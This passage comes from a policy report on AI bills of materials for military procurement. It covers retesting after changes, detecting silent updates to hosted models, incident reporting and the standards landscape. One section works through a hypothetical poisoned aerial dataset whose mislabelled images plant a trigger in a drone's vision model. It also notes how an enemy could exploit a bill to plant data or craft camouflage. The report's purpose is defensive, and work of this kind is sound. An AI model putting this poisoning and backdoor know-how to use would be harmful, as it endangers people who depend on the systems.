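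The policy is likely to become even more demanding. Basumallik and colleagues describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that gave the defence and intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes so they can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several companies. They find it unclear how this fits with the slower work under section 1533.

### Changes that should reopen approval

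Programmes cannot test every change in full and still meet a 30-day target, but they must test some changes for the original approval to keep its value. The manual requires each programme manager to set the criteria for retesting a system after it enters service. JSP 936 is more specific and requires new proof of performance after a substantial change to the host system, such as a new processor. After further training, testers must check a model's old behaviour as well as its new behaviour, because a model can lose abilities while it learns. For example, the drone's model might get worse in the desert as it improves in snow.

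A sensible set of rules for the drone might be:

| Change | Visible in the bill? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | Yes, as a new hash | Repeat the independent test |
| New training data | Yes, if the supplier declares it | Check its source and labels, then repeat the independent test |
| Different compression | Yes, as a new hash | Test the compressed model on the drone's chip |
| New inference library | Yes, as a new version | Scan for flaws; compare results on stored video |
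| New hosted language model | Only if the AI company announces it | Repeat the report-writing tests |
| New military use | Only if the bill states the approved use | Decide the required level of approval again |

A program can apply most of these rules by comparing the old bill with the new one. Suppose the subcontractor delivers version 1.5 of the vision model. The entries are invented:

| Field | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 | What the program does |
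|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | open-detector, revision 3b7e | open-detector, revision 3b7e | Nothing |
| Weight file | 9f2c... | 51be... | Orders a full test |
| Training data | Aerial photographs, ministry flights | Both, plus winter images | Asks for the new data card |
| Labels | Labelling firm | Labelling firm and an overseas subcontractor | Alerts a security officer |
| Inference library | 3.2 | 3.2 | Nothing |
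| Known limitations | Few images with snow | None stated | Asks for evidence |

The last row would be easy to overlook, and a program that reported only new components would miss it. The winter images may have solved the problem with snow, or somebody may have left the field blank.

Comparing the bills of materials for two versions can raise false alarms if the subcontractor has switched to another tool for generating them. Missing a real change is more dangerous, and this could happen if a supplier changed the weights but sent the old bill again. The program should therefore compute its own hash of the delivered file.

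### Detecting a silent change to a hosted model

Comparing bills of materials cannot reveal an unannounced change to the language model behind the API. The ministry's best protection is a contract that requires the provider to keep a named version available and give notice before any change.

The ministry can also check for changes by sending the same 200 questions every day and comparing the answers with a stored set. Hosted models may give slightly different answers even when nobody has changed them, so the ministry first has to measure the normal variation. If 190 of the 200 answers usually match, chance alone would produce a day with 180 or fewer matches about once in 375 runs. A daily test would therefore raise roughly one false alarm a year, and repeating the questions would show most of these to be false.

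This test detects broad changes, such as a new model, better than narrow ones, and it could miss a hidden trigger. The ministry would also have to vary the questions so that the company could not recognise them.

### The day a dataset turns out to be poisoned

Suppose a researcher finds that the 2024 release of the public aerial dataset contains 300 images in which trucks with a painted symbol are falsely labelled as civilian cars. The ministry holds bills of materials for 400 AI systems and responds as follows.

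1. **Identify the data.** The ministry obtains the dataset's identifier, the affected release and the hashes of the 300 images.
2. **Search the bills.** It looks for the dataset itself, other datasets derived from it, and models trained on any of them. It then follows the lineage links to later models.
3. **Check each match.** The drone subcontractor uses its cleaning records to find out whether it kept the 300 images. It needs the records because cropping changed the hashes.
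4. **Test the fielded model.** Testers add the symbol to pictures of trucks and see whether the model still recognises them.
5. **Choose a fallback.** Commanders decide whether to use an older model, restrict the system or switch it off.
6. **Repair and retest.** The subcontractor removes the false labels and fine-tunes again from a clean copy of the parent model. Continuing to train the poisoned model might leave the trigger in place.
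7. **Tell the others.** The ministry informs the units that fly the drone, other suppliers that use the dataset, and allies that bought the same system.

The search might give these results, again with invented numbers:

| What the bill shows | Systems | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The system's supplier used the dataset | 6 | Test immediately |
| A parent model's developer used it | 9 | Test soon, as later training may have weakened the effect |
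| Training data unknown or withheld | 85 | Question the suppliers; test the most dangerous systems |
| All training data listed, and the dataset is absent | 300 | None, if the bill is accurate |

The 85 uncertain systems would take most of the work. Recording their training data as unknown is useful because the search would have counted these systems as safe if their suppliers had left the entry out.

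The manual tells testers to support ways of returning a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. An earlier version may not help here, because if the subcontractor used the same dataset for versions 1.1 to 1.4, all four have probably learned the trigger. The ministry has to search the old bills of materials for a version made without the dataset, so it should keep the bill and the weights of every version it has approved. If there is no such version, drone crews can watch the video themselves until a repaired model arrives.

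If a public warning named the drone, the enemy would learn which symbol to paint on its trucks. The ministry might therefore warn users privately first, then publish the poisoned dataset's identifier without listing the weapons that depend on it. Complete secrecy would be hard to defend because civilian firms that use the dataset also need to know.

A ministry may hold hundreds of bills of materials but be unable to search them because they are PDF files stored in separate programme offices. It could test this with a drill in which staff try to list every system that contains a chosen harmless component, recording how long they take and how many systems they miss. The result would be a better measure of readiness than the number of bills collected.

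### Software written with a compromised model

A faulty AI model can also affect systems that contain no AI, if programmers used the model to write their code. A DoD instruction in force since 8 September would help, because it requires software projects to record the models, versions and significant datasets used to generate or test software (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). DoD describes this record as "analogous to the SBOM".

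If researchers found that a coding model inserted weaknesses into its programs, DoD could search these records for software the model had helped write. Such records could also have helped DoD determine where programmers had used Claude. However, they cover the tools used to make a program, not the models inside the finished product, so they would not show what the drone's vision model derives from.

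### Why AI has no settled catalogue of flaws

Software faults are relatively easy to search for because a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), gives each publicly disclosed flaw its own number and usually names the product and affected versions. The catalogue works for a fault in the drone's inference library, but it is harder to apply to faults in what a model has learned.

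A catalogue of flaws in AI models would need thresholds for acceptable error, and these depend on how the model is used. A program that runs an attacker's code is clearly faulty, but a vision model that misses 2 percent of trucks may be performing as promised. The same miss rate might be unacceptable in a system that looks for ambulances.

By the time a fault is found in a model, thousands of people may have fine-tuned, merged or compressed it and published the result under other names. Only some of these versions will have inherited the fault. Version numbers alone are not enough to identify the affected ones, so somebody has to test them.

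A software developer can often fix a fault by correcting a few lines and publishing a patch, but a model's developer may have to retrain the model, which can introduce new faults. The developer also cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. If the model is hosted, the company may fix the fault overnight, and outsiders would then be unable to reproduce it.

Defenders need to know a backdoor's trigger to test for it, but publishing the trigger also lets attackers use it at once. Publishing a software flaw carries the same risk, but a trigger may stay dangerous for much longer if users have to wait for a new model.

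US institutions have not filled the gap either. Wiley Rein's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD* (2026) notes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents or reports of AI vulnerabilities. NIST is considering new guidance on handling incidents.

### The reporting programme proposed in the House

In May 2026 the House Armed Services Committee's cyber subcommittee proposed such a programme for DoD. One official would manage the reporting, tracking, analysis and repair of incidents and vulnerabilities. An incident would include any event in which an AI system causes or could foreseeably cause unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits, or declines materially in performance. A vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness or systemic problem that could, for example, affect a mission or create a safety risk.

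The drone's mistaken labels would count as a vulnerability as soon as somebody discovered them, and as an incident if the drone then misidentified a truck. The programme would therefore cover faults that don't belong in an ordinary software catalogue.

Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any tier could make protected reports. Covering every tier could be valuable because an employee of a labelling firm may be the only person who knows that a colleague falsified labels. By contrast, the reporting duties in the Senate bill on frontier AI would apply only to companies with very large DoD contracts.

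If someone reported in good faith, DoD could not take adverse contract action against them "on the basis of that report alone". A small subcontractor might still fear that DoD would find another reason to act, or that the prime contractor would drop it. Wiley Rein finds the definitions very broad and suggests that companies may hesitate to share unfinished models. A narrower definition for models still in development would address this concern while still requiring companies to report faults in fielded systems.

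The proposal does not specify who would be required, rather than merely allowed, to report. Voluntary reports would probably over-represent faults that embarrass nobody. Contractors should check whether the programme remains in the text that the two chambers negotiated in December.

### A bill that could guide an attacker

An enemy who obtains a complete bill of materials can use it to look for weaknesses. If it names the open-weight parent of the drone's vision model, the enemy can download the parent and use it to design camouflage that may also fool the drone. The library version shows which software flaws to try, and the entry about snow suggests when to move trucks. If the bill names a dataset that the subcontractor plans to use again, the enemy also learns where to plant false images.

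Keeping the bill of materials secret gives only limited protection, since an enemy who recovers a crashed drone may learn the library version and the model's architecture anyway. It also hinders defenders, who cannot search for a component they do not know they have. The ministry therefore has to decide who may see each part of the bill.

**Access control.** The ministry can store the bills in a restricted database and let staff search it without downloading everything. It should log the searches and investigate unusual ones. The collection may need stronger protection than any single bill, because together the bills show which component the most weapons depend on. JSP 936 contains a similar warning that combining data can raise the classification of a model trained on it. Staff must also be careful about what they enter into AI tools. Harper reports that DoD forbids entering non-public documentation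 into unapproved generative AI services.

**Classified annexes.** The supplier can list component names and versions in the main bill, and put known limitations, attack results and details of secret datasets in a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues describe a similar arrangement, in which DoD must notify Congress of waivers to its policy on autonomous weapons in an unclassified document and may add a classified annex. The drone's main bill would still need to mention the annex. Otherwise, an engineer without clearance might assume that the model had no known weaknesses.

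The prime contractor can keep the full bill of materials and answer the ministry's specific questions, such as whether a product contains a certain dataset. This protects trade secrets and avoids collecting the records in one place. But it is slow if each firm has to ask its own supplier. With three tiers of supplier and 48 hours for each to reply, an answer could take six days. A firm may also go bankrupt, lie, or guess from the question what the ministry is worried about.

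A supplier could give the ministry only hashes of the component names, so that the ministry could search for a known name without reading the list. This protects very little when the components are public, because an attacker could hash the names of all the models on Hugging Face and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the hash calculation would stop outsiders from doing this, but anyone with the key could still try every name.

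For the drone, the ministry could reasonably hold the names, versions, hashes and lineage in its own restricted database, because it needs to search them within hours. Weaknesses and test results could go in the classified annex. The survey company could keep the names of its image sources, as long as an independent party held a sealed copy in case the company closed or refused to answer.

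## Standards bodies and the specifications still missing

A defence ministry can already require a bill of materials in a standard file format, but it cannot yet cite an agreed list of what an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) must contain or an agreed way to check one. Several bodies are working on parts of this problem. The fastest give defence buyers little formal role, and some of the slower ones have missed their own target dates.

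### What a contract can cite

The ministry could easily lose a dispute with the prime contractor if the drone contract required it to "follow the G7 guidance on SBOMs for AI". The contractor could deliver a bill with half the elements empty and argue that it had complied, because the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group states that its elements are not mandatory and create no requirements or standards.

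A contract that cites a standard should name a fixed version, so that a new edition cannot change the contractor's duties mid-contract. The cited text also has to separate requirements from advice. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a NIST draft, follows the convention of international standards, in which "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. Even a "shall" binds only those who have adopted the document. It determines whether a firm's claim to conform is correct, but the duty to conform has to come from the contract.

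Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, has written a guideline for ordinary SBOMs that a contract can cite by number (BSI, 2024). Version 2.0.0 of TR-03183-2 lists required fields, sets CycloneDX 1.5 as the oldest acceptable version of that format, and covers when the guideline takes effect and how the transition works. A ministry that cited it could reject an SBOM in an older version of CycloneDX without arguing over what the parties had meant.

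Four kinds of document are easy to confuse:

| Kind of document | What it settles | In the drone project | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data format | How to write the information down | The field for the vision model's parent | SPDX, CycloneDX |
| List of minimum elements | Which information to give | Whether the subcontractor has to name the parent | The 2026 SBOM baseline from CISA and its partners |
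| Control set | Which security measures to take | Checking the parent's hash before fine-tuning | NIST's SP 800-53 |
| Conformity test | How to decide whether the supplier complied | Comparing the weights with those of the declared parent | No agreed one for AIBOMs |

The subcontractor could deliver a valid CycloneDX file that omits the parent model, because the format's field for parent models is optional. The subcontractor could also name the parent correctly without having checked the downloaded files for tampering.

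### Formats with and without an official number

The Linux Foundation's SPDX project and OWASP's CycloneDX project release new versions every year or two. Anyone, including a defence contractor, may contribute. Both projects also work with formal standards bodies. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body IEC adopted SPDX as ISO/IEC 5962 in 2021. Ecma International, an industry standards body in Geneva, publishes CycloneDX as ECMA-424.

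The 2021 edition of ISO/IEC 5962 contains SPDX 2.2.1, which predates the project's AI fields. A contract that cited this edition would specify an international standard, but one with no proper place to record a model's training data. The drone contract should therefore cite the version of the format as well as its name.

Neither project can decide what a defence buyer needs to know, because each format has to serve games companies as well as air forces. Friedman and Leiserson therefore want an agreed list of elements that suppliers can express in either existing format, rather than a third format.

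### Documentation standards from ISO and NIST

The ISO and IEC committee for AI, SC 42, has existed since 2017, and ISO lists the American standards institute ANSI as its secretariat. National standards bodies vote on draft standards, and a draft needs approval from at least 75 percent of those voting, according to ISO (2026). An approved standard has authority in many countries, but reaching approval usually takes years.

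In June 2026 ISO listed dozens of published and planned SC 42 documents, none with "bill of materials" in its title. The closest was a framework for describing machine-learning models, which the committee had just registered as a project. Even without setbacks, contracts probably could not cite it before 2028.

NIST is trying to shorten the process by writing nearly complete drafts, called "zero drafts", and handing them to the standards committees. One of the two pilot topics is documenting datasets and models, which Amironesei and Dunietz's templates address. The other is testing and evaluation, for which NIST has published a detailed outline. NIST took comments on the documentation draft until 16 September 2026 and described the next revision as "possibly final".

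The draft then goes to INCITS/AI, the private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose it as a project, and SC 42 accept it, before the ordinary rounds of drafting and voting could begin. NIST does not expect to maintain the document after that, and other members could change it a great deal.

The current templates are a poor fit for defence. They are for public documents, and a supplier will not publish what it learned from a ministry's test flights. They cover a model's architecture and weights but not the system around it, such as a filter that blocks some of a language model's answers. Amironesei and Dunietz left out whole systems because practice in that area is less mature. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that this US advocacy group asked NIST to cover systems and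 to treat data provenance more clearly. The group also wanted developers to disclose any overlap between training and test data, which military testers need to know as well.

The draft lets organisations extend the templates through "profiles", which adapt the fields and requirements. DoD could use this feature soon by writing a defence profile that adds, for example, the country where people labelled the images. It would not need SC 42's members to agree about weapons first.

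### Security controls

NIST's SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security measures, called controls. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* explains that an overlay is a selection of controls from such a catalogue, adapted to a particular situation with extra guidance. NIST's AI overlays matter to contractors because section 1513 directs DoD to build on NIST's security publications where it can.

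NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses: language-model assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The project took its present name in October 2026, after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The work is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline (NIST, 2026), it moved the date to the third quarter, which ended in June, and promised the finished series in 2027 if resources allowed. In December, the January outline was still the newest overlay text on the project's page.

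The outline covers predictive AI, which includes the drone's vision model, though its two worked examples are forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants. It lists SR-04, the provenance control, only as a candidate. The overlay assumes a firm has already implemented NIST's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems, but that baseline does not include SR-04. If the final overlay also omits it, the subcontractor could comply with both the baseline and the overlay and keep no record of the model's parent.

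ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has been quicker, publishing its baseline security requirements for AI, TS 104 223, in 2025. They draw on a British code of practice. The requirements for developers include keeping an inventory of their assets and releasing hashes of the model components they pass on. Both are among the most useful things a drone maker could ask of its vision subcontractor, but TS 104 223 does not list the fields a bill of materials should contain.

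### The aviation standard

Aviation, unlike the rest of the field, has authorities that examine a product against agreed standards before it may fly. Since 2019, the engineering society SAE International and the European aviation body EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard of its kind.

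Existing aviation standards call for engineers to trace source code back to the requirement it fulfils, but nobody can do this with a model's weights. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for the US aviation regulator, describes the alternative, in which engineers treat the model and the data processing it needs as a single unit, then set requirements for that unit's performance, data quality and development process. For the drone, the unit would include the program that resizes each video frame, which is sensible because a change to the resizing can make a good model perform badly.

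The first edition covers only models that learned from labelled examples and do not change in service, so it suits the vision model but not the language model. Engineers cannot use it where a failure could have hazardous or catastrophic effects. It also omits information security, including deliberate poisoning, which a separate EUROCAE report will address.

Aviation assurance levels have a more basic limit for weapons buyers, because they reflect danger to the aircraft and the people in and around it. If the drone's camera software mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, the drone keeps flying normally. Even a rigorous airworthiness assessment could therefore barely cover the mistake the ministry fears most.

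EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists chairs from Airbus and Thales, which both sell to armed forces, but no defence ministry is among the listed leaders. Outsiders could also comment through EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The target publication date has moved from December 2025 to June 2026 and then to 31 December 2026, and in December the document was still a draft.

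### Lists that governments write together

The G7 cybersecurity agencies agreed on their 50 elements in about half a year. ANSSI credits the Italian and German agencies with negotiating the text. The agencies moved quickly because they kept the group small, deciding by consensus among themselves. None of the publishers is a defence ministry, and they left implementation details out of scope.

One expert told CyberScoop that the guidance provided a clear baseline where there had been none. Others doubted that organisations could implement it easily, or thought it neglected what happens while a system is running.

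The general SBOM baseline of July 2026 has wider support and a stronger link to defence. NCSC New Zealand's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) published* (2026) lists co-authors including the US National Security Agency, which is part of DoD, and agencies from India, South Korea and Poland. It also includes AI systems and hosted software among the components a bill can contain. CISA and these partners could add a short AI supplement more easily than a new group could start from scratch.

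NATO is the only candidate standards body in which defence ministries make the decisions. Its members adopt standardisation agreements and implement them in their own forces. NATO's Data and AI Review Board began work on a certification standard for responsible AI in 2023, but NATO does not appear to have published a specification for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs).

| Body | Nearest output | Who decides | Pace | Part played by defence |
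|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation (SPDX) | Test version of SPDX 3.1, January 2026 | Project contributors | New version every year or two | Anyone may contribute |
| OWASP and Ecma (CycloneDX) | Version 1.7, 2025 | Project contributors, then Ecma's members | New version every year or two | Anyone may contribute to the project |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Model description framework, newly registered in June 2026 | National standards bodies | Several years | Through national delegations |
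| NIST | Documentation templates, July 2026; overlay outline, January 2026 | NIST, after public comment | Overlays late | May comment; DoD must build on NIST's work |
| CEN-CENELEC | European version of ISO/IEC 42001, in preparation | National standards bodies in Europe | Several years | Through national delegations |
| ETSI | Baseline security requirements, 2025 | Member organisations | Faster than ISO on this topic | Open to member companies |
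| SAE and EUROCAE | Draft of ED-324 | Industry and aviation authorities | Seven years so far | Airbus and Thales supply the chairs |
| NATO | No AIBOM specification found | Member governments | Unknown for AIBOMs | Defence ministries decide |
| G7 agencies | 50 elements, May 2026 | The agencies, by consensus | Under a year | No defence ministry among the publishers |

### The military exemption in the EU AI Act

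The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that firms sell, or that anyone uses, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the vision subcontractor sells its vehicle detector only to defence ministries, the Act places no duties on that product, but it does apply if the subcontractor also offers the detector to a motorway operator. The Act also applies if somebody later uses the military drone for civilian work, such as looking for stranded cars after a flood.

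How much the subcontractor must then document depends on whether the Act classes the civilian use as high-risk. For high-risk systems, Friedman and Leiserson say the technical file mainly covers architecture, software components, training methods, datasets, data provenance and testing. Morgan Lewis points out that these contents overlap with the G7 elements. A firm in both markets would do best to keep one set of records, with the ministry's footage in a separate, restricted part.

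A firm that sells only to armed forces has no such legal duty to keep records. A ministry may therefore get better documentation from a company that also supplies motorway operators than from a specialist weapons maker, unless the ministry's contracts require equivalent records.

The exemption does not cover every supplier to an exempt system. A company that offers a general-purpose language model on the EU market must publish a summary of the model's training data, even if a defence ministry is one of its customers. The summary will not name every source, but the drone's prime contractor can read it without negotiating for access.

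European standards are unlikely to fill the gap. CEN and CENELEC's AI committee, JTC 21, mainly writes standards that support the EU AI Act, so it has little reason to deal with targeting or classified data. It can also be slow. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, their standard for AI management systems, in 2023, but iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001* gives January 2028 as the publication date of the European version.

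### Consensus with a deadline

Friedman and Leiserson think the gap lies between high-level policy and low-level file formats. Policymakers want transparency, and SPDX and CycloneDX can record almost anything, but nobody has settled what a supplier should normally provide. Customers therefore do not know what to ask for, and toolmakers do not know what to build.

They see two ways to close the gap. Either could work, but they think it risky to rely on one alone. Experts could negotiate a list, but without a customer demanding the result, the effort could lose direction or lose the firms whose agreement matters. A government could instead demand AIBOMs first, but suppliers would then face several incompatible versions and might oppose the whole idea. The recommendation is to do both at once. An independent non-profit would convene developers, buyers, security experts and officials to write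 the list, while the government committed in advance to requiring it.

Their model legislation works as follows:

1. An official convenes the working group and considers 21 suggested fields, without having to adopt them.
2. Within 540 days, the official publishes the minimum elements.
3. Within another 180 days, the government changes its purchasing rules so that every contract for an AI system includes an AIBOM.

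If Congress passed this at the end of December 2026, the list would be due in June 2028 and the change to the rules in December 2028. Friedman and Leiserson also propose an interim clause that would require the contractor to keep an inventory of its models, datasets, software, tools and services, but not to hand it over. The inventory would have to be good enough to assess new risks quickly. They cite as a precedent the payment card industry's security standard, which requires an inventory of custom software and third-party components without prescribing a format.

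For each proposed field, the working group would ask whether suppliers can readily obtain the information, whether it helps with security threats, and whether different firms can record it consistently in both formats. These are good tests for a general market, but they could exclude information that a defence ministry wants. The country where each photograph originated fails the first test because suppliers cannot readily obtain it. The warning that the drone's model was trained on few images of snow might also be excluded, because it concerns performance more than security.

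A deadline would prevent endless delay, but the working group could still produce a weak list. The largest AI companies would be members, and those that treat their training data as a trade secret would have a strong reason to argue for leaving it out. Friedman and Leiserson also argue that experts need a customer waiting for the answer, and an earlier effort supports their view. The SBOM for AI Tiger Team, an open group in CISA's SBOM community, set out to agree on ten fields for AI. People from CISA, Red Hat, MITRE and a Canadian university attended one of its meetings, according to its notes. The group produced a report on use cases, but in June 2026 Friedman and Leiserson still saw no broadly accepted minimum.

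### The case for a DoD mandate

DoD could skip the negotiation, publish its own list and refuse to buy AI without it. DoD is such a large customer that suppliers would soon pay for tools to fill in the form. Some are partly ready, since Friedman and Leiserson know of more than one major contractor that claims to produce AIBOMs internally. DoD could revise the list if it worked badly. Even a flawed list in 2027 would let DoD search for a model such as Claude, whereas a better one in 2029 would come too late for everything bought in between.

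US medical regulation shows that an SBOM mandate can work once a list of minimum elements exists, which is closer to Friedman and Leiserson's plan than to a mandate without a list. Since March 2023, makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration an SBOM, and the agency may refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient, according to Morgan Lewis. The US government had published the minimum elements for SBOMs in 2021, before Congress imposed that duty.

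Another US rule was weakened before it took effect. As part of a ban on certain Chinese and Russian technology, the Commerce Department proposed requiring importers and makers of connected cars to file a software or hardware bill of materials every year. Companies objected that the information was sensitive. Under the final rule, in effect since March 2025, they only have to certify that they have examined their supply chains and keep the evidence in case the department asks for it. Defence suppliers would raise the same objection with better reason, because their bills of materials could help an enemy.

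A purely American list would also burden allies. A subcontractor selling the vision model to both DoD and the British Ministry of Defence might have to describe the same images in two ways, and converting one description into the other could lose details.

### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting is that the standards are still changing, so a list fixed now could require suppliers to collect information that nobody uses. SPDX and CycloneDX are both preparing major changes, NIST has not finished its templates or overlays, and agents raise problems that few people had considered two years ago. Friedman and Leiserson share part of this concern and advise against writing specific fields into a statute. The White House has also moved away from uniform rules. In January 2026 its budget office withdrew the requirement for software suppliers to attest to their own security practices and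 left agencies to judge the risks themselves.

The case for waiting is weaker because the awaited documents are not close to publication. The aviation standard is a year behind an earlier target, the first NIST overlay has missed two target dates, and work on SC 42's framework has barely started. Meanwhile, suppliers keep training models. If the labelling firm does not record this year who labelled which batch, a standard published in 2029 will be too late to recover that information.

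DoD would probably do better to require a very short list of fields now and leave the disputed ones to the working group. The G7 agencies and Friedman and Leiserson already agree that a bill of materials should give a model's name, version, identifiers, hash, producer, licence and parent. DoD could require these seven fields in new contracts, accept "unknown" with a reason, and promise to adopt the longer list when it is ready. Suppliers would have to change their forms once, but DoD could search its new systems for a named model about two years earlier than under the model legislation.

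### What is still missing

The table lists each missing specification with the nearest existing text and the body that seems best placed to write the new specification. The choice of body is a judgement based on which bodies have the authority and which have done related work.

| Missing specification | Nearest existing text | Body best placed |
|---|---|---|
| An agreed floor | Friedman and Leiserson's starting list; the G7 elements | CISA, with DoD and an open working group |
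| A way to state unknowns | The 2026 SBOM baseline, which separates "unknown" from "withheld" | SPDX and CycloneDX, using the same codes |
| A classified annex | The UK's JSP 936, on classifying trained models | DoD, with the National Security Agency |
| Rules for hosted models and agents | SC 42's final draft on AI system logging; NIST's planned agent overlays | NIST |
| Shared identifiers | Package URL (ECMA-427); SWHID (ISO/IEC 18670) | Ecma, with the model hubs |
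| Recognised assessors | SC 42's requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems | SC 42 for general rules, DoD for defence |
| Acceptance between allies | NATO's STANAG 4107, on government quality assurance | NATO |

**Unknowns and identifiers** need the least new work. The two format projects could agree on codes for "never recorded", "supplier refused" and "classified", so that a ministry's software could sort gaps by the action each one needs. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tells whoever writes a bill to list every identifier that applies, which raises the chance that two bills for the same component share at least one. It suggests several, including the SWHID, which a program computes from the content itself, so identical files get the same identifier on every hub. Converting a model to another file format still changes its SWHID. Only a public register that links the different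 files of one model would solve this, and the hubs hold most of the information needed to build it.

DoD could specify the **classified annex** without an international committee, by deciding which fields belong in it, how the main bill should refer to it and who may open it. If DoD published the blank template, allies could copy it.

Hosted models and agents need rules for how they are operated over time, as well as a list of components. The AI company that supplies the model for the drone's reports should have to announce new versions and log which version answered each request. SC 42's logging standard, which was in its final approval stage in June 2026, could supply the rules for such a log. NIST has planned overlays for agents but put them last in the series.

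**Assessors** are harder to provide. SC 42 has published requirements for firms that audit AI management systems, the policies and procedures a company uses to run its AI work. An auditor could find the subcontractor's procedures excellent without discovering that one engineer had entered the wrong parent model. SC 42 is also drafting guidance for schemes that assess AI systems themselves. Assessors would still need security clearances and training in comparing weights and tracing datasets, and someone would have to decide whose reports count. DoD has suspended outside certification under CMMC, which makes it less likely to pay for this soon.

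**Acceptance between allies** can build on STANAG 4107, under which one NATO member's government inspectors can check a supplier on behalf of another. A small country that buys the American drone could ask DoD to confirm the vision model's lineage and the labelling firm's records, without needing its own experts or access to the supplier's secrets. The agreement covers quality assurance in general, so NATO would have to specify what an inspector should examine in a model or dataset. The buying country would still need to test the drone in its own conditions.
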